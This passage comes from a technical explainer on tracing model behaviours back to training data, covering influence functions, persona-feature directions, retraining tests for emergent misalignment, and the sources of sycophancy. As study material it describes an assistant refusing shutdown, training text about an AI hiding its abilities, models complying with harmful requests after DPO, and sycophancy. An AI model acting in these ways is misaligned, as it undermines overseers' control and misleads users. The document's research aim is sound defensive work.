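Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. H is the Hessian, a table that describes how the average loss curves as the weights change, and H Δ is approximately the change in the average loss's gradient after the shift. Solving for the shift gives

Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Let f be a measure of the behavior, such as the log-probability of a refusal. The shift changes f by ∇f · Δ, and dividing by ε gives the influence:

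influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive influence means that more weight on z would increase the behavior. Adding a second copy of z to a dataset of N examples corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N.

Consider a model with only two weights. The behavior gradient is (1, 1), so raising either weight increases the behavior equally fast. The curvature is 2 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, and the weights don't interact. Training example A would have a lower loss if the first weight were higher, and example B if the second were higher:

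| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| H⁻¹ × loss gradient | (−0.5, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Influence | 0.5 | 2 |
| Influence if curvature is ignored | 1 | 1 |

The two examples push equally hard on the weights, but B has four times the influence. High curvature means that the loss on the rest of the training data rises quickly as a weight moves, so A can't move the first weight far. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, a second copy of A would raise f by about 0.0005 and a second copy of B by about 0.002.

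Real networks don't satisfy the assumptions behind this derivation. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well. Some curvatures are then zero or negative, and the formula no longer works. Researchers therefore use a version of the Hessian without negative curvatures and add a small constant, called damping, to every curvature. With damping of 0.5, the curvatures in the example become 2.5 and 1, and the influences become 0.4 and 1.

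These changes also affect what the result means. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that the damped formula approximates a small adjustment to the finished model that makes it fit z slightly better while keeping its weights and outputs close to what they were. The formula would probably miss any example whose main effect was to reorganize the network early in training.

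### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with 52 billion weights it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Grosse and colleagues instead used an approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC).

EK-FAC first treats the layers as independent, which leaves one smaller table per layer. Each weight in a layer connects an input to an output, and its gradient is the product of a number for the input and a number for the output. If those two numbers are statistically independent, the layer's table can be reconstructed from two much smaller ones, one for pairs of inputs and one for pairs of outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the layer's table has 16 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have 17 million in total.

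The independence assumption is only roughly true, so the last step corrects part of the error. The two small tables define a set of perpendicular directions in the space of the layer's weights. EK-FAC measures the curvature along each direction from sampled gradients instead of calculating it from the tables.

Researchers also save time by computing H⁻¹∇f only once for each behavior, which gives (0.5, 2) in the two-weight example. They then multiply this by each training example's gradient and reverse the sign to get that example's influence. But they still need a gradient for every training example, and for a whole pretraining corpus this would take as much computation as pretraining the model. To avoid this, Grosse and colleagues either shortlisted the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query or scanned about 10 million unfiltered texts for many queries at once.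 Shortlisting takes less computation, but it can miss influential texts related to the query only in meaning.

In tests on models with up to 810 million weights, EK-FAC approximated the intended curvature adjustment about as well as a much slower standard method, and better than ignoring curvature. It is less good at predicting the results of actual retraining. In their paper on *Bergson*, a software library for this kind of analysis, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 400 times and compared the results with predictions from summed influence scores. The average rank correlation was 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.98 for MAGIC, which works backward through every step of training. MAGIC needs the complete training run, so outside researchers can't apply it to the original training of a released model. Because EK-FAC's correlation is low, an example's exact place in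 its ranking is weak evidence that the example mattered.

### First results on large models

Grosse and colleagues studied four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. In one test, they looked for the training texts that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, these texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise unrelated to it. For the largest model, the texts included a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

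Another query was a plan for making as many paperclips as possible. One highly influential text for the smallest model was the word "paper" repeated many times, while one for the largest model discussed how an advanced AI might hide its abilities to protect itself. Larger models therefore seem to learn more from texts that share a theme with the reply, even if the wording is different.

Influence was also spread across many texts. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1 percent of texts accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. A developer who deleted only the few most influential texts would probably leave most of the positive influence on the behavior in place.

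Word order had a surprisingly large effect on influence. The researchers wrote training texts about a fictional country whose first president was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much each text influenced the model's completion of "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Texts that mentioned the office before the name had consistently high influence. When the name came first, the influence was much lower, and removing the rest of the sentence made no difference, so only the name seemed to matter. A list of influential texts could therefore omit some that state the fact in question.

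The queries about shutdown and paperclips came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the calculations used pretrained models. The results can offer evidence of how such a reply became possible, but not of why the assistant gave it. This seriously limits their use for studying refusal, since the refusal direction seems to develop mostly after initial training. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends EK-FAC to models trained in several stages. Grosse and colleagues also left out the weights of the attention heads. In the 2025 paper's tests on a tiny model, leaving these out lowered the accuracy score fairly modestly, from 0.612 to 0.523.

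### Why a single reply is a poor target

Suppose the query is one refusal to state the lethal dose of morphine. Its gradient reflects everything that would make those particular words more likely, including discussion of morphine, doses and hospitals. A training text about morphine can therefore rank as more influential than an example that taught the model to refuse.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions. When asked about getting revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. The researchers grouped the influential training examples by the SAE features active on them. With ordinary influence functions, the top features included ones for legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

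A controlled test supports part of this concern. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They kept the queries that only the model trained with those sentences got right, then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, 66 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19 percent mentioned both.

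The results for grammar were better but uneven. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences contained the target pattern, but for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", at most 30 percent did. Many of the sentences without the target pattern were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but could help a model learn them.

The size of the gradients can also distort a ranking. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) studies online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts at a task. Influence scores for a particular behavior identified the relevant training steps 4.1 to 4.9 times as well as chance, but so did a control that used only the size of the gradient and ignored the behavior. The scores had found steps where the model learned something, rather than the attempts that taught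 the behavior. Many researchers avoid this problem by scaling all gradients to the same length, but that can favor very short texts. In the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, 22 percent of the top-ranked sentences for facts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

### Summing over many queries

The simplest remedy is to average the behavior gradient over many episodes of the class. The formula is linear in ∇f, so this gives the same result as computing the influences for each episode separately and averaging them.

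Suppose each refusal's gradient is 1 along a weight for refusing and 3 along a weight for its own topic. If we ignore curvature, a training example that raises only the topic weight has three times as much influence on that refusal as one that raises only the refusal weight by the same amount. Averaging the gradients over ten refusals on ten different topics reduces each topic's entry to 0.3 but leaves the refusal entry at 1, so the example that raises the refusal weight now ranks higher.

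Averaging can't remove something that every episode shares, such as polite English. That requires a contrast set. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "noticed themselves" and "noticed herself". Their target was the model's preference for the correct sentence:

preference = log P(correct sentence) − log P(incorrect sentence)

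One study averaged influence over 307 to 462 pairs for each of 15 grammatical phenomena, giving more weight to pairs where the model's preference was weak or wrong. It then took the 60,000 most influential training sentences that didn't contain the phenomenon. These sentences overlapped in wording with the pairs only 1.15 to 1.33 times as much as random sentences did.

Training new models without these sentences lowered accuracy on new pairs by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing similar random sentences did. It also lowered accuracy more than removing the 60,000 sentences with the most word overlap. This is good evidence that a target built from many contrasts can find causes that a word search would miss. But the models had only 67 million weights, and grammar is an unusually convenient case because its pairs can be closely matched, whereas a refusal and an answer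 to the same medical question differ in nearly every word.

### Weighting replies by a judge's score

A researcher can get a contrast without writing matched pairs by sampling several replies to the same question. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, whose retraining experiments come later, did this for emergent misalignment. They sampled ten replies to each question, and a judge scored them. The behavior gradient for a question is then

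∇f = sum over replies of (reply's score − average score) × ∇log P(reply)

Suppose four replies get sycophancy scores of 8, 6, 1 and 1. Subtracting the average, 4, gives them weights of 4, 2, −3 and −3. These weights add up to zero, so anything that makes all four replies more likely by the same amount cancels out. Examples that only taught the model to write English or give advice should therefore rank lower.

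The method needs replies to the same question that differ in the behavior. If a model refuses a question every time, all the weights are zero, so the question contributes nothing. The judge's mistakes also carry over into the results.

### Replacing the reply with a direction

Kowal and colleagues instead measure how strongly a reply activates a direction v in the model, such as a difference in means, a probe or an SAE feature. If a(x) is the activation at the chosen layer for a prompt and reply x, the measure is v · a(x). Concept Influence is the ordinary formula with this measure in place of the reply's log-probability:

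Concept Influence of z = −∇(v · a(x)) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The published formula omits the minus sign, but it is needed if a positive score is to mean that z increases the trait.

The calculation still requires example replies. Kowal and colleagues used the replies that a judge rated highest for the trait, and using one reply worked about as well as averaging over five. The wording of these replies affects the score only by changing the direction. For the revenge question, the top SAE features now concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality, and most of their influence came from the harmful half of the training data.

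#### Three shortcuts

Concept Influence is no faster than ordinary influence functions, but successive approximations lead to much faster methods. Let J(x) be a table of how each weight affects each number in the activation a(x), and let g be the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to its own activation at the same layer. By the chain rule, the full score is

−vᵀ J(x) H⁻¹ J(z)ᵀ g

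The first shortcut replaces H with the identity matrix, which treats every curvature as 1. In the two-weight example, A and B would then be tied:

−vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ g

The second replaces J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix as well. This drops the calculation of how a weight change made for the training example would carry over to the test reply, so the test reply no longer affects the score:

−v · g

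The third replaces −g with a difference between two activations, one for the training reply y and one for the model's own reply y′ to the same prompt p:

v · [a(p, y) − a(p, y′)]

This substitution is plausible because −g points toward activations that would make the training reply more likely, and the difference also points toward the training reply. But the two needn't be parallel, so the step isn't strictly derived.

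The result is the projection difference, a score that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in their 2025 work on persona vectors. A persona vector is a difference in means for a character trait such as sycophancy. Their method can extract one automatically from a written description of the trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, the projection difference can flag training examples that ordinary content filters miss but that are likely to change a model's character.

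Dropping the model's own reply from the projection difference leaves a dot product, v · a(p, y), which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter. It can give a high score to a training reply that has the trait but teaches the model little, because the model's own reply would have scored almost as high. Suppose one training reply scores 6 along the sycophancy direction where the model's own reply would have scored 5.5, and another scores 4 where the model's own reply would have scored 1. Vector Filter ranks the first higher (6 against 4), but the second is more likely to change the model, and the projection difference ranks it higher (3 against 0.5).

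Kowal and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Time | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | Any way to specify which aspect of the reply matters |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | Effects on the reply that don't pass through the direction |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | Also the curvature and the link between weight changes and the test reply |
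| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | Also what the model would have replied without the training |

The first two times exclude estimating the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider. If the time grows in proportion to the data, scoring 100,000 examples would take about 33 hours with Concept Influence and 1.6 hours with Vector Filter. The two fast methods need only the original model, so a developer could also use them to screen a dataset before fine-tuning, whereas Concept Influence is used to explain a model that has already been fine-tuned.

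### How well Concept Influence worked

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half bad:

- **Misaligned Opinions** answers political questions with strong bias and invented statistics.
- **Bad Medical Advice** includes a suggestion that a person with diabetes skip every third dose of insulin.
- **Insecure Code** contains programs with security flaws.
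- **GSM8k Mistakes** contains wrong solutions to school math problems.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset and ranked the examples with all four methods. They then removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, fine-tuned again, and had a judge score the new model for "evil" or sycophancy from 0 to 100.

For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Removing the examples it ranked highest reduced the trait, and training only on the top 10 to 20 percent could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. The effect was clearest for insecure code, where the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1. Kowal and colleagues report in their summary that the selected examples gave a score of about 10.

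The fast methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. They were less reliable on the math mistakes, where Vector Filter sometimes completely failed to identify the bad examples. A wrong sum may barely activate an "evil" direction, even if training on many wrong sums makes the model worse. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference was the best method on the opinions and medical data. Kowal and colleagues suggest that Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting what the model would have said anyway helped.

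These results are encouraging, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Half of each dataset was harmless, so a method could do well by separating bad examples from harmless ones even if it ranked the bad ones incorrectly. The ordinary influence functions also used only the replies with the highest trait scores, with no low-scoring ones for contrast. So the experiment doesn't show whether Concept Influence is better than weighting replies by a judge's score.

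Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OASST1, a real dataset of human-written assistant conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter, the simplest method, gave the best result. Training on only the 5 percent of the data it ranked safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but an evil score of only 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept very little data, and better when they kept more than 10 percent.

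Other attempts to filter data with similar methods have had mixed results. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used probes to find the training data that had made OLMo 2 7B comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse. Filtering out that data and retraining significantly reduced the behavior. But *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that, for broad behaviors learned in fine-tuning, removing data flagged by probes, judges or activation-based methods often worked less well than removing data at random.

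### When the methods disagree

Different methods can produce quite different lists of influential training examples for the same behavior. In Kowal and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence was only 0.37 to 0.45 on every dataset except the medical one. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or word overlap, agreed moderately well. Agreement between methods that used different kinds of information was low and depended on the task.

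A developer therefore can't choose the fastest method and assume that it approximates the others. Concept Influence also depends on how well its direction represents the behavior. If a refusal direction mostly represents harm, the top training examples will be those that taught the model to recognize harm. If a direction accounts for only part of a behavior, like the reply direction for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, tracing it could miss much of the training data responsible for the rest. Weighting replies by a judge's score avoids this problem because the judge scores the replies themselves, but the results depend on the judge. An example that ranks highly under both methods is a better candidate for a retraining test than one that ranks highly under only one.

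## Testing data explanations by retraining and by comparing training stages

An influence score predicts how a model would change if a developer changed its training data. The prediction may be wrong because the formula assumes a tiny change in one example's weight, whereas a developer trying to fix a model would remove hundreds or thousands of examples at once, and the remaining ones might teach the same behavior. Testing the prediction requires retraining the model without those examples and measuring what changes.

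### Designing a retraining test

Suppose a developer removes the 1,000 training examples ranked as most influential on a model's harmful answers, retrains the model, and gets fewer harmful answers. The ranking could still be wrong, because training on less data might have had the same effect whichever 1,000 examples were removed. The developer should therefore train another model without 1,000 random examples for comparison. Repeating some of the remaining examples, so that every model gets the same number of training steps, also helps separate the effect of the examples' content from the effect of the amount of training.

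The top-ranked examples may also just be the ones that look most harmful. To check this, the developer can use a simple content classifier to choose the 1,000 examples instead. If that works equally well, the influence calculation added nothing.

Each version needs several training runs, because two models trained on the same data can behave differently. The starting values of the new weights and the order of the examples are random and depend on a number called a seed.

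The developer should also measure whether the model still learned the narrow task that the dataset directly teaches. A model fine-tuned on insecure code might become less malicious in general only because it learned less from the data as a whole, including less about writing insecure code.

### Removing bad advice

Paulo and colleagues ran this kind of test on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The fine-tuned model answered 44 general questions ten times each, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and the researchers counted scores below 3 as misaligned. The judge considered more than 95 percent of the original model's answers aligned. After fine-tuning, about 45 percent of the answers were misaligned.

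The researchers then removed 20 percent of the training examples in different ways and retrained. Their content classifier was WildGuard, a model that detects harmful requests and replies.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
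| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Each filtered version had 12 training runs, combining four random initializations with three data orders. The repeated runs make a change as small as 5 percentage points easier to detect. If a model's 440 answers were independent, its misalignment rate would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the difference between two single models would have a standard error of about 3.4 points. With 12 runs of each version, the sampling error in that difference falls to about 1 point, although variation between training runs adds further error.

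Removing the least influential examples made the model worse, probably because the more influential ones then made up a larger share of the data. Repeating examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference, so the result didn't depend on the amount of training. Ranking examples by length or training loss helped little.

WildGuard may have done badly here because every example was bad advice, so it had to rank them by its confidence that each was harmful. Paulo and colleagues therefore also trained a model on equal amounts of good and bad advice. They measured how well each method separated the two with the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random bad example above a random good one. WildGuard scored 0.9998 and EK-FAC, the influence function approximation, scored 0.9171. Yet removing the 20 percent of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left the model slightly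 less misaligned than removing WildGuard's top 20 percent, even though WildGuard's contained more of the bad advice.

These results are compatible because removing 20 percent of a dataset that is half bad leaves most of the bad advice in place. Even a perfect classifier would leave the remaining data 37.5 percent bad. It therefore matters which bad examples are removed, and a classifier that only separates good from bad can't distinguish among them. However, EK-FAC's advantage was small on the mixed data and much clearer when all the advice was bad.

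The influence scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. The researchers divided the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each. Models trained on more influential groups were generally more misaligned. Compared with a model trained on a random group of the same size, misalignment was about 20 points higher for the most influential group and about 20 points lower for the least influential.

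Examples with low influence could still be harmful. Training on only the least influential 5 percent produced a model with a misalignment rate of about 20 percent, compared with up to 60 percent for the most harmful selection of that size.

The check on the narrow task weakens the result somewhat. A model trained on only the least influential 20 percent gave bad advice in the narrow domain slightly less than 80 percent of the time, down from about 95 percent. So the ranking partly measures how strongly an example teaches the bad advice itself, not only how far the effect spreads.

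It is also unclear what makes an example influential. One of the most influential examples advises someone with a career gap to claim they were working undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends an introductory course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. These examples suggest that blatantly wrong advice is more influential, and influence did correlate moderately with wrongness and overconfidence. But selecting data by a language model's ratings of these and three other properties changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence.

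#### Using one model's scores on another

Scores would be more useful if a developer could compute them once and use them for many models. Paulo and colleagues tested this on models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families with about 1 to 14 billion weights. Training on bad advice made all of them misaligned, but the most influential examples differed between models. The rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for automotive advice, and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement.

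Retraining gave a more encouraging result. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models usually moved misalignment in the expected direction, but less than filtering with OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family weren't clearly better substitutes. A developer could therefore use another model's scores to find data to consider removing, but would need to retrain their own model to know whether removing that data changes the model's behavior.

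#### A test with the opposite winner

A similar experiment in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* had a very different result. J Rosser and Dohun Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, which made 18.7 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers misaligned. They then removed 6,000 examples with each method and retrained:

| Method | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
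|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 163 | 0.0% |

Removing the examples that EK-FAC selected worked hardly better than removing random ones, while removing those selected by a judge that read the examples eliminated the misalignment. Much of the judge's success is probably due to the amount removed. Half of the data was bad and the researchers removed half, so a good classifier could find nearly all the bad examples without having to rank them against one another.

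That doesn't explain why EK-FAC did so poorly. It left fewer bad examples than comparing activations did, but led to twice as much misalignment. A developer who expects to find and remove all the bad data should therefore try a judge first. Influence functions seem more promising when much of the bad data will remain, or when all of it looks equally bad.

### From persona features to pretraining data

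The retraining results don't explain why training on bad career advice makes a model malicious in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for an explanation in the model's activations. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

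They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from pretraining text. For each feature, they measured how much its average activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, and they kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. They then steered the original model with each one and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while making no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.

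The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, because this is an easy way to reduce the training loss. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so a model trained on bad car advice may suggest robbing a bank to someone who needs money. Consistent with this account, another model also became broadly misaligned when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward it for wrong answers, without showing it any examples of them.

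They also varied the proportion of bad data in a training set of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75 percent of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active at only 5 percent bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero, so monitoring it could give developers an early warning. But the researchers had chosen the feature because it was linked to this kind of misalignment, so the result is weaker evidence that features would reveal a problem nobody had anticipated.

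Reversing the misalignment took surprisingly little retraining. After 35 training steps on secure code, a model misaligned by insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1 percent of the time. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 percent, even though health advice teaches nothing about secure code. A persona shared across subjects would explain this. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so writing insecure code and giving misaligned answers are at least partly separate behaviors.

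#### Can the documents produce the behavior?

The texts on which a feature is most active show what it responds to, but they may not be the texts from which the model learned it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful advice and another on good advice about the same subject, then compared the two copies.

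The researchers selected about 30 features per model from those that differed most, choosing ones whose descriptions suggested a connection with misalignment, such as manipulation or sarcasm. About a fifth of these caused misalignment when used for steering. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, for prompts that try to turn an assistant "evil", raised the share of misaligned answers to 62 percent, compared with at most 35 percent from fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features from the same lists had almost no effect.

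The models' pretraining data is secret, so Vetter and colleagues searched a million documents from a public collection of web pages, ranking them by each feature's average activation. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic political posts.

They then fine-tuned three of the models on the documents they had found. A language model wrote a suitable user request for each document, and another cleaned up the formatting while preserving the human author's text. In a second version, a language model used the document only as inspiration for a new request and reply. The results were quite different:

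- The human-written documents never caused much misalignment without making the model incoherent. The highest rate was 4.6 percent, with 32 percent of answers incoherent.
- The newly written replies raised misalignment in Gemma 3 27B to 10.4 percent, with fewer than 10 percent of answers incoherent.
- Replies inspired by random documents raised it to only 4.0 percent.

Across models and training settings, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with the selected documents as with random ones, so the content of the documents contributed to the effect. But content alone wasn't enough. Either the question-and-answer format or something about text written by language models also mattered, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

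It also doesn't show that the models' persona features originally came from such documents. Fine-tuning a finished assistant on a web page is very different from including that page among trillions of words of pretraining text. The direct test would be to pretrain a model without these documents and check whether the features still form. Vetter and colleagues didn't have the computing resources for that, so the pretraining origin of persona features is still a hypothesis.

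### Tracing a behavior to preference data

Researchers can run a stronger test when they have both the training data and the model from just before the relevant stage. Assistants usually go through at least three training stages. Pretraining uses large amounts of general text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example replies. Preference training then uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for this stage, makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

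Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri at Goodfire studied a fault that appeared in OLMo 2 7B during DPO. The SFT model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, with or without the instruction "no more than 50 words". The DPO model also refused the plain request, but it complied 95 percent of the time when the request included the length limit.

To trace this behavior, they collected 150 prompts on which only the DPO model complied, and only when the request included an instruction of this kind. For each prompt, they had the SFT model read both models' replies and subtracted its average activation on the SFT reply from its average activation on the DPO reply. The average of these differences gave one direction for the behavior. They call it a probe, although it is a difference in means. Each training pair also gets a direction:

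pair direction = average activation on chosen reply − average activation on rejected reply

Each pair's score is the cosine similarity between the two directions. In the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen reply complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected reply refused. The lowest-scoring pairs showed the reverse.

Xiao and Aranguri then changed the dataset and repeated DPO from the same SFT model. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8 percent of the data, reduced harmful replies by 63 percent on prompts from real users. Filtering with a language model judge or a gradient-based method gave smaller reductions, although both did better than the direction when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the direction, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

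Swapping the chosen and rejected replies in the same 30,000 pairs reduced harmful replies by 78 percent, with a small loss in math performance. This is particularly good evidence about the cause, because the swap changed only which reply was preferred and kept all the prompts and replies. Twenty language models had written the replies, and removing every pair with a reply from any of four of these models reduced the behavior by 84 percent.

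#### Behaviors that survive filtering

The fault in OLMo 2 was unusually specific, and broader behaviors have been harder to remove. Rosser and Lee trained a small version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors, including refusing requests, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of the seven, filtering the data worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings", yet removing the highest-ranked tenth of the data didn't reduce how often the model called users' feelings valid.

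Some of these habits appeared even when the researchers trained the model only on coding problems. The model may have already learned them as part of an assistant's character, which almost any fine-tuning on assistant replies would bring out. Refusal was the exception, because it didn't increase after training on code alone. It fell when the researchers removed the highest-ranked examples and rose when they added such examples to the coding data.

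For a behavior that filtering can't remove, researchers can still ask a less detailed question: at which stage of training did it appear?

### Which stage produces sycophancy?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed human choices between pairs of replies in an Anthropic dataset. Other things being equal, people somewhat preferred replies that matched the user's beliefs. A model trained to predict these choices also gave higher scores to truthful replies, so the data favored truthfulness as well as agreement with the user.

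Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such preferences would increase sycophancy. At first, its direction depends on the covariance between agreeing with the user and receiving a high reward, measured over the starting model's replies. If a reply either agrees or doesn't, and the starting model agrees with probability p, then

covariance = p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for not agreeing)

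Preference training makes a model agree more often if agreeing replies receive higher rewards on average. The size of the initial effect depends on the covariance between agreement and reward. If the model agrees with probability 0.5 and the reward gap is 0.4, the covariance is 0.1. If it agrees with probability 0.02, the same gap gives a covariance of only about 0.008. Preference training therefore has its largest initial effect on a habit that the model already has, so evidence that preferences reward agreement doesn't rule out that the habit came from an earlier training stage.

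*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets and finds less pressure toward agreement than the usual account suggests. Chosen replies were somewhat more validating than rejected ones on average, but the two were often tied, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

#### Measuring sycophancy at each stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the usual account directly. They ran three tests of sycophancy on three open model families whose developers had released a checkpoint, or saved copy, from each training stage. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after a rebuttal, and the second measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion when given two options. The third covers social sycophancy, such as validating the user or accepting a questionable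 premise.

| Test | Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
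| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues also report that the SFT models' scores were at least 92 percent of the scores after preference training and at least 85 percent of the final scores. They conclude that pretraining and SFT are the main sources of sycophancy.

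The evidence is strongest for social sycophancy, where SFT raised scores by 27 to 35 points. The opinion results are weaker evidence, because a model that ignored the user's opinion would still agree half the time. OLMo 3's agreement was 29.6 points above this 50 percent baseline after SFT and 43.5 points above it at the end of training, so SFT accounts for 68 percent of the final excess, rather than the 85 percent calculated from raw agreement rates. Most of the later increase came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

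Yang and colleagues also computed a sycophancy direction for each model and measured how strongly the training data activated it. SFT and preference data had similar average scores in SmolLM3, while SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3 and lower in OLMo 3. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets. Many examples in those datasets described named people and used words such as "pleased" and "glad".

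However, the amount of data does not reliably predict its effect. DPO learns from the difference between two replies, so a small average difference could matter even if neither reply is very sycophantic. In all three families, the chosen replies scored higher than the rejected ones. The direction may also partly reflect a cheerful style. In OLMo 3, adding the direction barely increased sycophancy on open-ended questions, from 27.2 to 28.0 on a 100-point scale.

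#### How much a model yields, and on which questions

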